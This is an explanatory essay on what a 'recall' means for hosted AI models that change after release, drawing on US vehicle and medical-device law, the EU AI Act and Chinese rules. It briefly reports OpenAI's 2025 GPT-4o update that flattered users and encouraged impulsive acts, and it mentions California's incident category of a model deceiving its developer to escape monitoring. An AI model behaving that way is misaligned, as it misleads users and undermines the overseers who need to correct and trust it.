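# What a recall means for an AI model that is updated continuously in the field

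## What is a recall, and how is a deployed AI model changed?

A product recall is a manufacturer's procedure for dealing with a safety problem in goods people already own. The procedure developed around products that don't change after they are made. A car that leaves the factory in January is the same car in June, it has an identification number, and its owner can drive it back to a dealer.

A hosted AI model, which runs on its provider's computers and answers requests over a network, fits this procedure badly. Its users have no copy to return. The provider can change the model from one week to the next, and many users would not notice. If a provider discovers that its model behaves dangerously and replaces it overnight, people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a recall or only maintenance.

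### The four parts of a recall

In the broad sense, a recall is a duty to find a safety problem, notify those affected, provide a remedy, and account for the result. Some laws use the word more narrowly, for instance only for getting goods back from consumers.

US vehicle recalls date to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which Congress passed after traffic deaths rose in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which now administers the act, got its present name and its autonomy within the Department of Transportation in 1970.

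According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, a recall starts when the manufacturer or the agency determines that a vehicle creates an unreasonable safety risk or fails to meet a minimum safety standard. The manufacturer must then repair the vehicle, replace it, refund the owner or, in rare cases, buy it back. NHTSA also tells owners that this duty is the same for mechanical, electrical and software faults.

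An ordinary dealer repair has all four parts. Toyota reported the finding to its dealers in *Safety Recall 25TA15 (Remedy Notice)* (2026). A bolt can come loose inside the inverter, a power-electronics unit in the hybrid drive system, and the car can then lose power or catch fire while it is on. For notice, Toyota planned to inform owners in early July 2026 and told dealers to stop selling affected new cars from stock. The remedy is a free inspection, followed by repair or replacement of the inverter, with 2.6 to 4.6 hours allowed for a repair. For accounting, Toyota put the share of cars needing parts at 20% and said it would monitor that figure, while NHTSA monitors the manufacturer's overall handling of the recall.

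A recall begins before the repair is ready, because a manufacturer files its report with NHTSA once it has determined that there is a defect, and the parts may come much later. NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026) shows that 79% of vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025 had a final remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the vehicles. In 41 recalls, covering about 6 million vehicles, owners waited more than a year for a fix, with only the finding of a defect and perhaps a warning in the meantime.

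### What a hosted AI product is made of

Someone who types a question into a chatbot is using several pieces of software together, and the provider can change most of them separately.

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model turns input into output. Changing them usually means more training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI trained the model on examples of good answers, then had it write responses and rewarded the better ones. It then tested the result and tried it on a small group of users. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind in about a year.

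System instructions, or the system prompt, are text that the provider places before every conversation. Editing them requires no training. The safeguard layer consists of the classifiers, filters and instructions that run around the model. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring that checks the model's work as an agent and can stop a conversation for review (OpenAI, *Changelog*). Routing determines which model or version answers a request. A provider can use routing to send requests to a fallback model when the requested model is blocked or withdrawn. Stored user memory is information from a person's earlier conversations that the product feeds into later ones.

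Some parts of a deployed model can be changed faster than others, as an OpenAI incident in 2025 shows. The company rolled out a GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces both prompts, and the earlier one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. On Monday OpenAI started returning everyone to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Finding and correcting what had gone wrong in training took longer than either the prompt change or the rollback.

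User memory complicates a rollback because restoring the old weights would not by itself delete what the product had stored about a user since the update. OpenAI said that in some cases user memory had made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

A developer can also change the system that runs the model. In February 2026 OpenAI made two models about 40% faster without changing their weights. In September it fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Both models kept their names, though their behaviour on images had changed.

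*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts such changes into three layers: the model itself, the system around it (prompts, classifiers, routing, tools), and the surface through which people reach it, such as a chatbot or a developer interface. The paper points out that current governance frameworks mostly concern the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system layer. A recall rule that covered only new weights would have missed OpenAI's Sunday-night fix, and it would also miss faults that arise in the system layer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

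Chauvin and colleagues tried to measure from the outside how often models change without an announcement. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model endpoints (network addresses at which a model answers) and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the first word fragment of its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something behind the endpoint has changed. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, and none across 19 OpenAI endpoints.

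So the typical endpoint in the study's sample did not change every year, let alone every week. The figure is probably an underestimate, since the study set a strict threshold for counting a change and could test only endpoints that return probabilities. It also could not distinguish new weights from new server software. When asked, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Consumer chatbots change more often. OpenAI offers developers a model name, chat-latest, that tracks the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's changelog has six entries releasing or updating it between 5 May and 24 November 2026.

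### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

Developers who build on a hosted model call it by name through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. The name can refer to a snapshot, which is a dated version of the model that the provider promises not to change, or it can be an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. Version pinning is a developer's choice to keep calling one snapshot instead of an alias.

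On 13 January 2026, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini to a snapshot from December 2025. Customers who called the alias got the new version automatically, but they could still use the old one by calling gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. Google's Gemini aliases work similarly and always point to the latest stable model, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented DeepSeek releases in nineteen months behind the single name deepseek-chat.

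A developer who uses someone else's code library normally picks a version, tests it and decides when to move to the next. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that hosted models break this arrangement because their behaviour can change while the version and the address stay the same.

A model's name may not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two. Anthropic promises to keep the weights of each snapshot constant, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for choosing each next word fragment) can change, which occasionally shifts the model's behaviour slightly. In a recall, the provider can therefore strengthen the safeguards around a pinned model without breaking its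 promise, but it can also weaken them.

All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer versioned names, but only five document a snapshot that customers can pin, and only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot is using.

### Hosted models and open weights

A provider can make all these changes only to a model it runs. Some developers instead publish a model's parameters, known as open weights, so that others can download them and run copies the developer does not control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible, since anyone can download, modify and share the files and use them on their own computers.

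*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer can do about a dangerous model after release: block certain users, limit the number of requests, filter outputs or remove features, prohibit some uses, or shut the model down. These measures were proposed for models that people reach through an interface, and the paper warns that the restrictions are largely unenforceable for open-source models.

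Models hosted by a company other than their developer fall between these cases. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until 10 September, as Abraham and Bucknall note. Companies such as Together AI and Groq host open-weight models for paying customers. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected, 34 affected open-weight models, so a customer who chose such a model for its stability may still receive updates made by the hosting company.

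### Recalls and similar events

Customers can lose a model, or find it altered, for reasons that have little to do with safety. The main terms are these:

- A recall is the whole duty, from finding to accounting. Toyota's inverter campaign is an example.
- A withdrawal ends or suspends supply, whether or not a repaired version follows, as with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after an order from the US government.
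- A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025.
- A routine update changes a product without a safety problem as the reason, like the speed improvement of February 2026.
- A retirement ends support for an old model on a schedule. OpenAI gave notice on 11 June 2026 that the GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 would shut down on 11 December.
- An outage is a temporary failure. When an OpenAI model is overloaded, the customer's program receives an error message and has to try again later.

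The terms overlap because some describe what a provider does to a model and others describe why. A rollback can be the remedy in a recall, or it can just undo an unpopular update. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, so a retirement on short notice may be a safety measure even if it isn't called one. For cars, Smith's *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* classifies software updates by purpose. An update that fixes a safety problem is a recall, while one that improves an already reasonably safe system is not.

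### An invented example

Suppose a provider hosts a model and also lets some customers run their own copies. In this invented example, the model handles 10 million requests a day. Of these, 7 million (70%) come through an alias, 2.5 million (25%) go to pinned snapshots on the provider's servers, and 500,000 (5%) go to the customers' copies.

If the provider finds a dangerous fault and points the alias to a repaired version, it changes the answers to 7 million requests a day. If it adds a filter to the safeguard layer around all its hosted versions, it reaches 9.5 million, including the 2.5 million sent to pinned versions, although the faulty weights stay in use behind the filter. Neither step affects the other 500,000, a number the provider would have to estimate because those requests never pass through its servers. The percentages count requests, not customers, so one hospital group on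 a pinned snapshot could account for a large part of the 2.5 million.

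## Does a safety fix sent over the air count as a recall?

Carmakers ran into this problem years before AI providers did. They can also change a product remotely after selling it. Under US law, an update that fixes a safety problem is a recall. It is much less clear what counts as a safety problem and who gets to decide.

### The duty under US law

The recall duty covers safety defects as well as breaches of federal safety standards. Section 30102 of the U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2022) defines safety defects broadly, so a defect can be in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. It defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public from unreasonable risk of accidents, and from unreasonable risk of death or injury when an accident happens. A program that brakes too late can therefore be a defect, just as a weak brake hose can.

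Under section 30118 of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify the government, owners, purchasers and dealers. The U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance* requires a manufacturer that has to give notice of a defect to remedy it too. A manufacturer that sends out the repair first must still give notice.

The U.S. Code's *Notification procedures* requires the notice to include a clear description of the defect, an evaluation of the risk and an explanation of how to get a remedy, among other items. The manufacturer then reports on the campaign every quarter for two years and once a year for three more. Release notes for a software update rarely contain this much, and nobody has to file them with a regulator.

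These duties apply however the repair reaches the car. The sections that create them are titled in terms of notification and remedies, and "recall" is the everyday name for the two together. If NHTSA chose another public name for remote repairs, manufacturers would still have to give the same notice.

### When is a risk unreasonable?

The statute sets no threshold for a defect. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, which includes misuse the manufacturer could have foreseen. To judge whether a number is significant, the court looked at the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safe driving. In a 1977 case about carburettors that could start engine fires, the same court held that the government need not wait for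 serious injuries, because Congress passed the act to prevent them.

In a September 2016 enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies, NHTSA said that when it assesses a possible safety defect, it weighs how likely a harm is, how often it could occur, how severe it would be and whether engineers know the root cause. A low frequency counts for less when the possible harm is substantial. A fault that cuts the steering on a very small share of journeys is therefore probably a safety defect, while one that freezes the radio display every week may not be. In the same bulletin, NHTSA treated vehicle software as equipment covered by the act.

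Software can have a defect even when it works as designed. Tesla designed its Full Self-Driving beta so that cars could roll slowly through some stop signs. In early 2022 it recalled 53,822 cars because of this function and switched it off remotely.

### The emergency-light update of 2021

The test case for remote repairs came from an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021 after a series of collisions with parked emergency vehicles. *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall* (Morris, 2021) reports 12 crashes into first responders' vehicles, some of which caused injuries.

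In late September Tesla sent certain models an update without filing a recall. The update let Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, alert the driver and change the car's speed.

In a letter to Tesla on 12 October, NHTSA (2021) said that any manufacturer whose over-the-air update "mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk" to safety must file a recall notice with the agency. The notice is due within five working days of when the manufacturer knew, or should have known, of the defect.

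That sentence is conditional, and NHTSA did not declare Autopilot defective. It asked for the facts that would help it decide:

- the events, internal investigations and studies that led to the update, including any incidents on the road that had motivated it;
- the models that received the update, how Tesla had chosen them, and why some cars could not accept it;
- for each crash already under investigation, whether the update would have changed the timing or the outcome;
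- whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, its technical or legal basis for declining.

Tesla had until 1 November to answer. If it failed to answer fully, it risked penalties of up to $22,992 per violation per day, capped at about $115 million. CBS News reported that Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said NHTSA clearly wanted a recall.

Tesla does not appear to have filed a recall for the emergency-light update. By the end of October, however, it had filed one for a new version of the Full Self-Driving beta, which had produced false collision warnings and could brake without reason. Tesla reported a recall of 11,704 cars even though it had already fixed the fault remotely. NHTSA expanded the Autopilot investigation in June 2022 to cover some 830,000 cars, and Tesla recalled about 2 million in December 2023 over the system's checks on driver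 attention. By then Tesla had filed many recalls for remote fixes, so in practice the agency's principle had largely prevailed. It had still not been publicly settled whether the emergency-light update repaired a defect or improved a sound system.

### The Full Self-Driving recall of 2023

In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars that had the Full Self-Driving beta or were about to get it. Despite its name, the system required a driver to supervise it. NHTSA was concerned that a car using it could go straight from a turn-only lane, enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping completely, enter a junction on a yellow light without due caution, or adjust its speed too little when the speed limit changed.

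According to Tesla's report to NHTSA, the agency told the company of its concerns on 25 January and asked it to file a recall. The two sides met several times over the following days. On 7 February Tesla decided to carry out a recall "out of an abundance of caution", though it said it did not agree with the agency's analysis. The company had found 18 warranty claims, from May 2019 to September 2022, that might be related, and knew of no injuries or deaths. The remedy was a free over-the-air update.

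The procedure thus produced a notice and a repair without anyone ruling on who was right. This is probably good for owners, since a formal dispute could have left the old software on the road for much longer. It helps the next manufacturer less, because there is still no decision on how badly a supervised system may drive before its driving counts as a defect.

### The quarrel over the word

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, objects to calling over-the-air fixes recalls. In September 2022 NHTSA announced a recall of 1.1 million Teslas whose windows could press too hard on a person before reversing, a fault Tesla planned to fix remotely. Musk called the terminology "outdated & inaccurate", described the update as tiny and said that Tesla knew of no injuries, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls*. After the 2023 recall he called the word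 anachronistic and "just flat wrong".

He has a point about how people hear the word "recall". Owners may think they have to book a workshop visit, as InsideEVs notes, and news readers may imagine a million cars going back for a new part. Manufacturers must also mail owners a letter even when the repair is finished. Teslarati, a news site friendly to Tesla, reported that these letters had become a running joke among electric car owners. An owner who has received several letters that need no action might throw away one that does. Neither outlet offers evidence that this happens, but it is the most serious practical worry about the present system.

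The other complaint is that a recall count puts trivial faults beside grave ones. Teslarati contrasts an update that slightly enlarged three dashboard icons in about 2 million Teslas with Toyota's recall of the bZ4X, an electric car whose wheels could come off. The totals can mislead too. Dealership Guy, a trade newsletter, reported that Tesla recalled 5.1 million vehicles in 2024, more than any other manufacturer, but only about 39,000 of them for physical repairs. Ford recalled over 4 million, more than 3 million of them for physical repairs. Neither way of counting measures danger, because counting every recall gives an icon change the same weight as a loose wheel, while counting only physical repairs leaves out dangerous software faults such as driving through stop signs.

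Critics of the window and icon recalls tend not to mention that the cars in both broke a specific federal standard, so NHTSA did not need to find an unreasonable risk. The statute also lets the government exempt a manufacturer from the notice and remedy duties if a fault is inconsequential, after inviting public comment. Someone who finds the icon recall absurd has a complaint about the standard for warning lights or about how manufacturers use the exemption, and renaming the recall would not address either complaint.

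The main reply to Musk comes from Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, who argues that an easy fix does not make the underlying problem less serious. The difficulty of a repair determines what it costs the manufacturer and the owner, but it does not change the risk people faced, or the injuries they suffered, before the repair arrived.

A filing also serves people who never receive the update notice. Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall* mentions owners who want to make sure the repair has been done and buyers who need to know about a car's safety problems. A filing could also help a driver who crashed before the update, because a silent repair removes the future danger without telling that driver that the manufacturer later found a fault.

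Smith proposes keeping the word "recall" but adding an adjective, and has distinguished "physical recalls" from "virtual recalls" since 2012. A virtual recall generally doesn't inconvenience the owner and should reach nearly every car, and Smith thinks news reports ought to make that clear at the start. He also concedes that mailing letters about finished repairs may be a little anachronistic. His proposal seems the better position because it addresses the fair part of Musk's objection, about needless alarm, without changing the duty.

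A manufacturer that can act within seconds also has to decide that quickly what to do about a dangerous feature. Smith writes that it can disable the feature entirely, keep it running in a reduced mode, or leave it available until a fix is ready. The manufacturer must also decide how much to test the fix before sending it. Smith cites the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner on which software meant to solve a hardware problem created new ones.

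### Improvement or silent repair?

A manufacturer can handle a mere improvement through a technical service bulletin or what the industry calls a customer satisfaction campaign. Smith accepts that the line between improvements and recalls is often disputed, and he expects remote updates to make such disputes more common.

Whether an update repairs a defect or just improves the product is a legal question about the car as it was before the update, so reading the code can't answer it. Two hypothetical carmakers might send out identical code for recognising emergency lights at night. At the first, drivers and existing sensors cope well with emergency vehicles, there is no pattern of crashes, and the engineers have found a way to do better, so the update is an improvement. At the second, the engineers have traced a series of crashes to the system's failure to see the lights, so the update probably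 repairs a defect.

The company holds most of the evidence about that earlier state, which is why NHTSA asked in 2021 about the incidents that prompted the update and whether the update would have changed outcomes. Incidents that prompted an update are good evidence of a defect, though not conclusive, since companies also study crashes to improve sound products. Evidence that an update would have changed outcomes is weaker still. Automatic emergency braking would have prevented many crashes of older cars that lacked it, but its absence did not make those cars defective. Evidence that an update would have helped therefore has to be considered together with how often the failure occurred and how severe it was.

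A manufacturer of driver-assistance software can argue that the supervising driver should have seen the fire engine, so a system that missed it was still reasonably safe. The 1975 wheels decision weighs against this argument, because inattention is a kind of misuse that the manufacturer can foresee. Under the same decision, courts should compare failure rates with those of similar parts, but a new kind of software may have few comparable parts.

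The manufacturer first decides whether there is a defect. If it does nothing, the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* lets the government make an initial decision that a defect exists and publish its reasons in the Federal Register. The government can only make a final decision, and order the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect, after the manufacturer and other interested people have had a chance to respond. This can take a long time. In September 2023 NHTSA made an initial decision on about 52 million airbag inflators, most of them made by the supplier ARC Automotive. Almost a year later it issued a supplementary initial decision and asked for more comments. A remote update takes days, so the software may be many versions old by the time a contested case ends.

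Koopman told Transport Topics that each over-the-air update also puts companies at risk, because NHTSA might call it a "stealth recall" weeks later. If that risk were large, manufacturers might hold back useful improvements or file recalls for harmless ones. Tesla filed the FSD recall without agreeing that it was needed, which suggests that filing under protest is often easier than contesting a recall. The risk should be smaller for a company that records, before it releases an update, what prompted the change and why it judged the earlier version safe. With such a record, the company could answer most of NHTSA's 2021 questions.

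### How the rules have moved

NHTSA long declined to adopt a separate term for over-the-air recalls. Dealership Guy reported that in December 2024, after Tesla remotely repaired tyre-pressure monitoring in nearly 700,000 vehicles, the agency for the first time formally labelled an over-the-air recall as different from one that needs a visit. This is close to what Smith had proposed. The label changes how the public sees a recall, but manufacturers still have to file.

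The letters have been harder to change. In 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA to require electronic notice in addition to first-class mail. The agency published a first proposal in 2016 and a revised one, *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025), in January 2025. The revised proposal would require a manufacturer to first make all reasonable efforts to reach each owner through individual contact details. The manufacturer would use other electronic means for owners it could not reach that way, and would have to send the agency its plan for doing so. The heading on the letter would become "URGENT SAFETY RECALL".

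This would mean that an owner who has just received a letter about a finished repair also gets an email. NHTSA reasons that repeated messages through several channels persuade more owners to get a repair done, drawing on the Takata airbag recalls, which required owners to visit a workshop. That argument is much weaker when the car has already installed the fix.

H.R. 7389, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 5 February 2026, would have let manufacturers send notices by email, with paper for owners who asked for it. It would also have delayed the duty to notify until the manufacturer had actually decided that a defect or noncompliance existed. In its 2021 letter, NHTSA relied on a stricter reading, supported by a 1987 court decision, in which the duty applies once the manufacturer should have known. The bill kept the obligation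 to decide in good faith, but it would still have given a better defence to a company that was slow to draw the obvious conclusion from its crash data.

That section is missing from the contents of a replacement text dated 19 May, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026). The replacement also reverses the rule on letters. Paper stays the default, and an owner may ask for electronic notice only, free of charge, and may later change their mind. The two versions differ on unrepaired cars as well:

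| Subject | Bill as introduced, February 2026 | Replacement text, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of notice | Email allowed; paper if the owner asks | Electronic notice alone only if the owner asks |
| When the duty to notify begins | When the manufacturer decides that there is a defect or noncompliance | No such section |
| Cars that miss their repair | NHTSA studies the causes, then acts on them | NHTSA acts on causes that earlier official studies identified |

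The committee sent an amended bill to the full House on 21 May by 48 votes to 1, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that supported the bill, expected Congress to include it in the large transport funding law that comes up every five years. By the autumn, Congress had not passed that law and had instead extended the existing programmes to 11 December, according to Obando's *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (2026). After the November elections, Davis's *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026) discussed which text should be the starting point for a long-term bill in 2027. The recall provisions are therefore still proposals.

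In China, by contrast, the market regulator told carmakers in 2020 that an over-the-air update that removes a defect is a recall and needs a recall plan. On 28 February 2025 the regulator and the industry ministry issued a joint notice on market approval, recalls and online software upgrades for connected cars. Carmakers must file upgrades with the authorities before sending them out, and must follow the recall procedure when an upgrade is meant to remove a defect. The authorities have also warned companies against using upgrades to conceal defects.

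The Chinese system differs from the US one mainly in which updates the regulator is told about. In the US, manufacturers file with NHTSA when they have concluded that there is a safety defect or noncompliance. NHTSA has to notice other updates itself and ask about them, as it did in 2021. Chinese authorities also receive filings about upgrades that the manufacturer regards as ordinary, so they can question that classification in advance. This means more paperwork for manufacturers and may delay harmless improvements. Both countries use the word "recall" when a safety defect is fixed over the air. In September 2025, for example, the Chinese regulator announced that the carmaker Xiaomi was recalling 116,887 SU7 electric cars because their motorway driving assistance could fail to recognise or respond adequately to some unusual situations. The remedy was an over-the-air update.

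## Which updates to an AI model would count as a recall?

Car regulators in the US and China decide whether an update is a recall based on why the manufacturer sent it. Under the European Union's AI Act, it depends on what the update does to the system, so a repair that leaves an AI system running is usually not a recall, however dangerous the fault was.

### Repair and recall under the EU AI Act

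The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a recall as a measure taken on a system that deployers already have, with the aim of returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. Deployers are people and organisations that use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A withdrawal aims to stop a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

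*Article 20* of the EU AI Act lists repair separately from recall. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts emergency calls or screens job applicants. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The last two options overlap, since Article 3 treats disabling as a form of recall.

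Suppose a provider learns that its emergency-call software gives some heart attacks low priority. If it sends every dispatch centre a corrected version, it brings the system into conformity. If it switches the software off at those centres, it recalls the system. If it only stops supplying new centres, it withdraws the system, and existing centres keep using the faulty version. If this were a safety defect in a car, US law would treat the corrected version as the remedy in a recall.

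Whichever action the provider chooses, it must inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers and importers. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and tell the market surveillance authorities what was wrong and what it did about it. Patching a system without giving these notices could therefore break the law, even though the patch isn't a recall. The main difference from vehicle law is who gets the notice. A car's owner receives a letter, but Article 20 doesn't entitle the heart patient whose call waited too long to be told about the fault.

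An update probably does not count as a recall merely because it replaces an earlier version of the model. A lawyer could argue that each version is a separate system, so replacing it takes that system out of service. But every safety patch would then be a recall, and "bringing the system into conformity" would have almost no meaning. The argument is stronger when a provider shuts down a snapshot that some deployers had chosen and were still using, because those deployers can no longer use it.

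### When the EU rules apply

Article 20 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including the two examples above. For AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation left the definitions of recall and withdrawal unchanged.

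Even after the rules start to apply, they won't cover a high-risk system that was already on the market until its provider significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Retraining an old model to remove a dangerous fault might count as a significant change and subject it to all the requirements for high-risk systems, while adding a filter around it might not. The provider would then have a reason to prefer the filter, even where retraining would be safer.

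Article 20 does not apply to driving software in cars, which EU vehicle law governs instead. The European Union has now also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must add several of the Act's requirements to the machinery rules, but it does not have to include Article 20. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission may limit Article 20 where the product's own law gives at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits.

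Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems, so Article 20 will not apply to them. A narrower duty to repair does apply, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. The EU now prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report. A provider that ignores a reported way around its image filter may therefore be offering a prohibited product. The provider has to fix the filter, but the fix does not count as a recall.

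### Corrections and enhancements in medical devices

American medical-device rules are closer to the vehicle rules, and they have covered software for years. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines a recall as a company's removal or correction of a marketed product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers in violation of its laws and would take legal action against. A correction can be a repair, modification or adjustment made without moving the product, so a software patch counts as a correction.

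The FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) describes an enhancement as an improvement to a device that already complies with the law. The FDA gives the example of a blood test whose manufacturer claims a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that the test detects 95% of the samples containing a certain substance. If the sensitivity has fallen to 90%, restoring it to 95% is generally a recall, whereas raising it to 98% when the test still achieves 95% is an enhancement.

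Two of the FDA's other examples concern software for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. Enlarging the display because users asked for it is an enhancement, but fixing a display that doesn't show drug-delivery settings the way the manufacturer promised is generally a recall.

This test has an advantage over the vehicle test because the FDA can often compare a device's performance with the manufacturer's published specification, whereas NHTSA has to argue about whether a risk is unreasonable. The FDA also treats a rising failure rate, or a new way of failing, as a possible sign that a device no longer performs as represented.

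The FDA then sorts recalls by danger. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. In Class II, the harm is temporary or reversible, or serious harm is unlikely. In Class III, the product is unlikely to harm anyone's health. Similar classes for cars would answer the complaint that a recall over dashboard icons counts the same as one over loose wheels.

The rules do not count a stock recovery as a recall. A stock recovery covers products still under the company's direct control, but only if the company has released no part of the affected batch for sale or use. Once customers are sending requests to a model, the provider has released it for use, even if the weights never left its own computers.

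### What device makers must report

According to the eCFR, a manufacturer must report a correction to the FDA within ten working days of starting it if the correction is meant to reduce a health risk or remedy a violation that may create one. The report describes what prompted the correction, what the company has done and plans to do, any injuries, the number of devices, and the customers who received them. Filing the report is not an admission that the device hurt anyone. Companies that, like Tesla, want to fix a product without conceding a defect therefore have less reason to avoid filing.

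The FDA's reporting deadline runs from the start of the repair, whereas NHTSA's five working days run from when the carmaker knew or should have known of the defect. Under the FDA's rule, an AI provider that can patch a model in an afternoon would report the fault after fixing it. NHTSA's rule would give the public earlier warning if a provider knew of a dangerous fault but hadn't begun to fix it.

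It is also unclear whether a company must report a safety improvement to a compliant device. The eCFR exempts an improvement from reporting only if it doesn't reduce a risk to health or remedy a violation. The FDA's 2014 guidance, however, counts safety improvements to compliant devices as enhancements, which it exempts from reporting. A patch that makes a compliant device less dangerous thus seems to need a report under the regulation but not under the guidance. Only the regulation is binding, so a cautious company would report.

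If a company decides not to report a correction, it must write down what happened, what it changed and why it didn't report. A designated person has to review the reasons, and the FDA can inspect the file.

### Changes approved in advance

Makers of medical devices that use AI can also get permission for some updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their expected effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer with such a plan can make the covered changes without submitting a new marketing application for each one.

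A change made under an approved plan can still be a recall, because the plan only determines whether the company needs new permission. The FDA's 2014 guidance leaves the permission question aside. For example, a company might have an approved plan to retrain its model every three months and use one of those rounds to remove a dangerous error. It would need no new application, but the retraining would still be a correction, and probably a recall.

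The idea would suit AI providers that update often, because a regulator could review the method once instead of reviewing each result. It works less well for unforeseen problems such as new bypasses, which nobody can list in advance, although a plan could cover the routine of adding new attack examples to a classifier's training data and rerunning fixed tests.

How any of this applies to generative AI is still undecided. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA asked for views in August 2026, in a discussion paper it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The agency had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

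Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said which generative AI functions count as devices. The law firm thinks formal policy could take months or years. The FDA is clear that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplies the underlying model. The agency has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates of that model, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

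The company with the legal duty to recall a product may not know that the model inside it has changed. A hospital product could become dangerous after its supplier updates a model for unrelated reasons. The amended AI Act addresses a similar problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to have a written agreement that specifies the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its duties.

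### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply more directly to the companies that build the largest models. Both laws require developers to report incidents, but neither requires a separate report when a developer repairs a model.

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows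 a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may mention its patch in the description but does not have to do so or show that the patch worked. New York's law follows the same general approach, with a 72-hour deadline.

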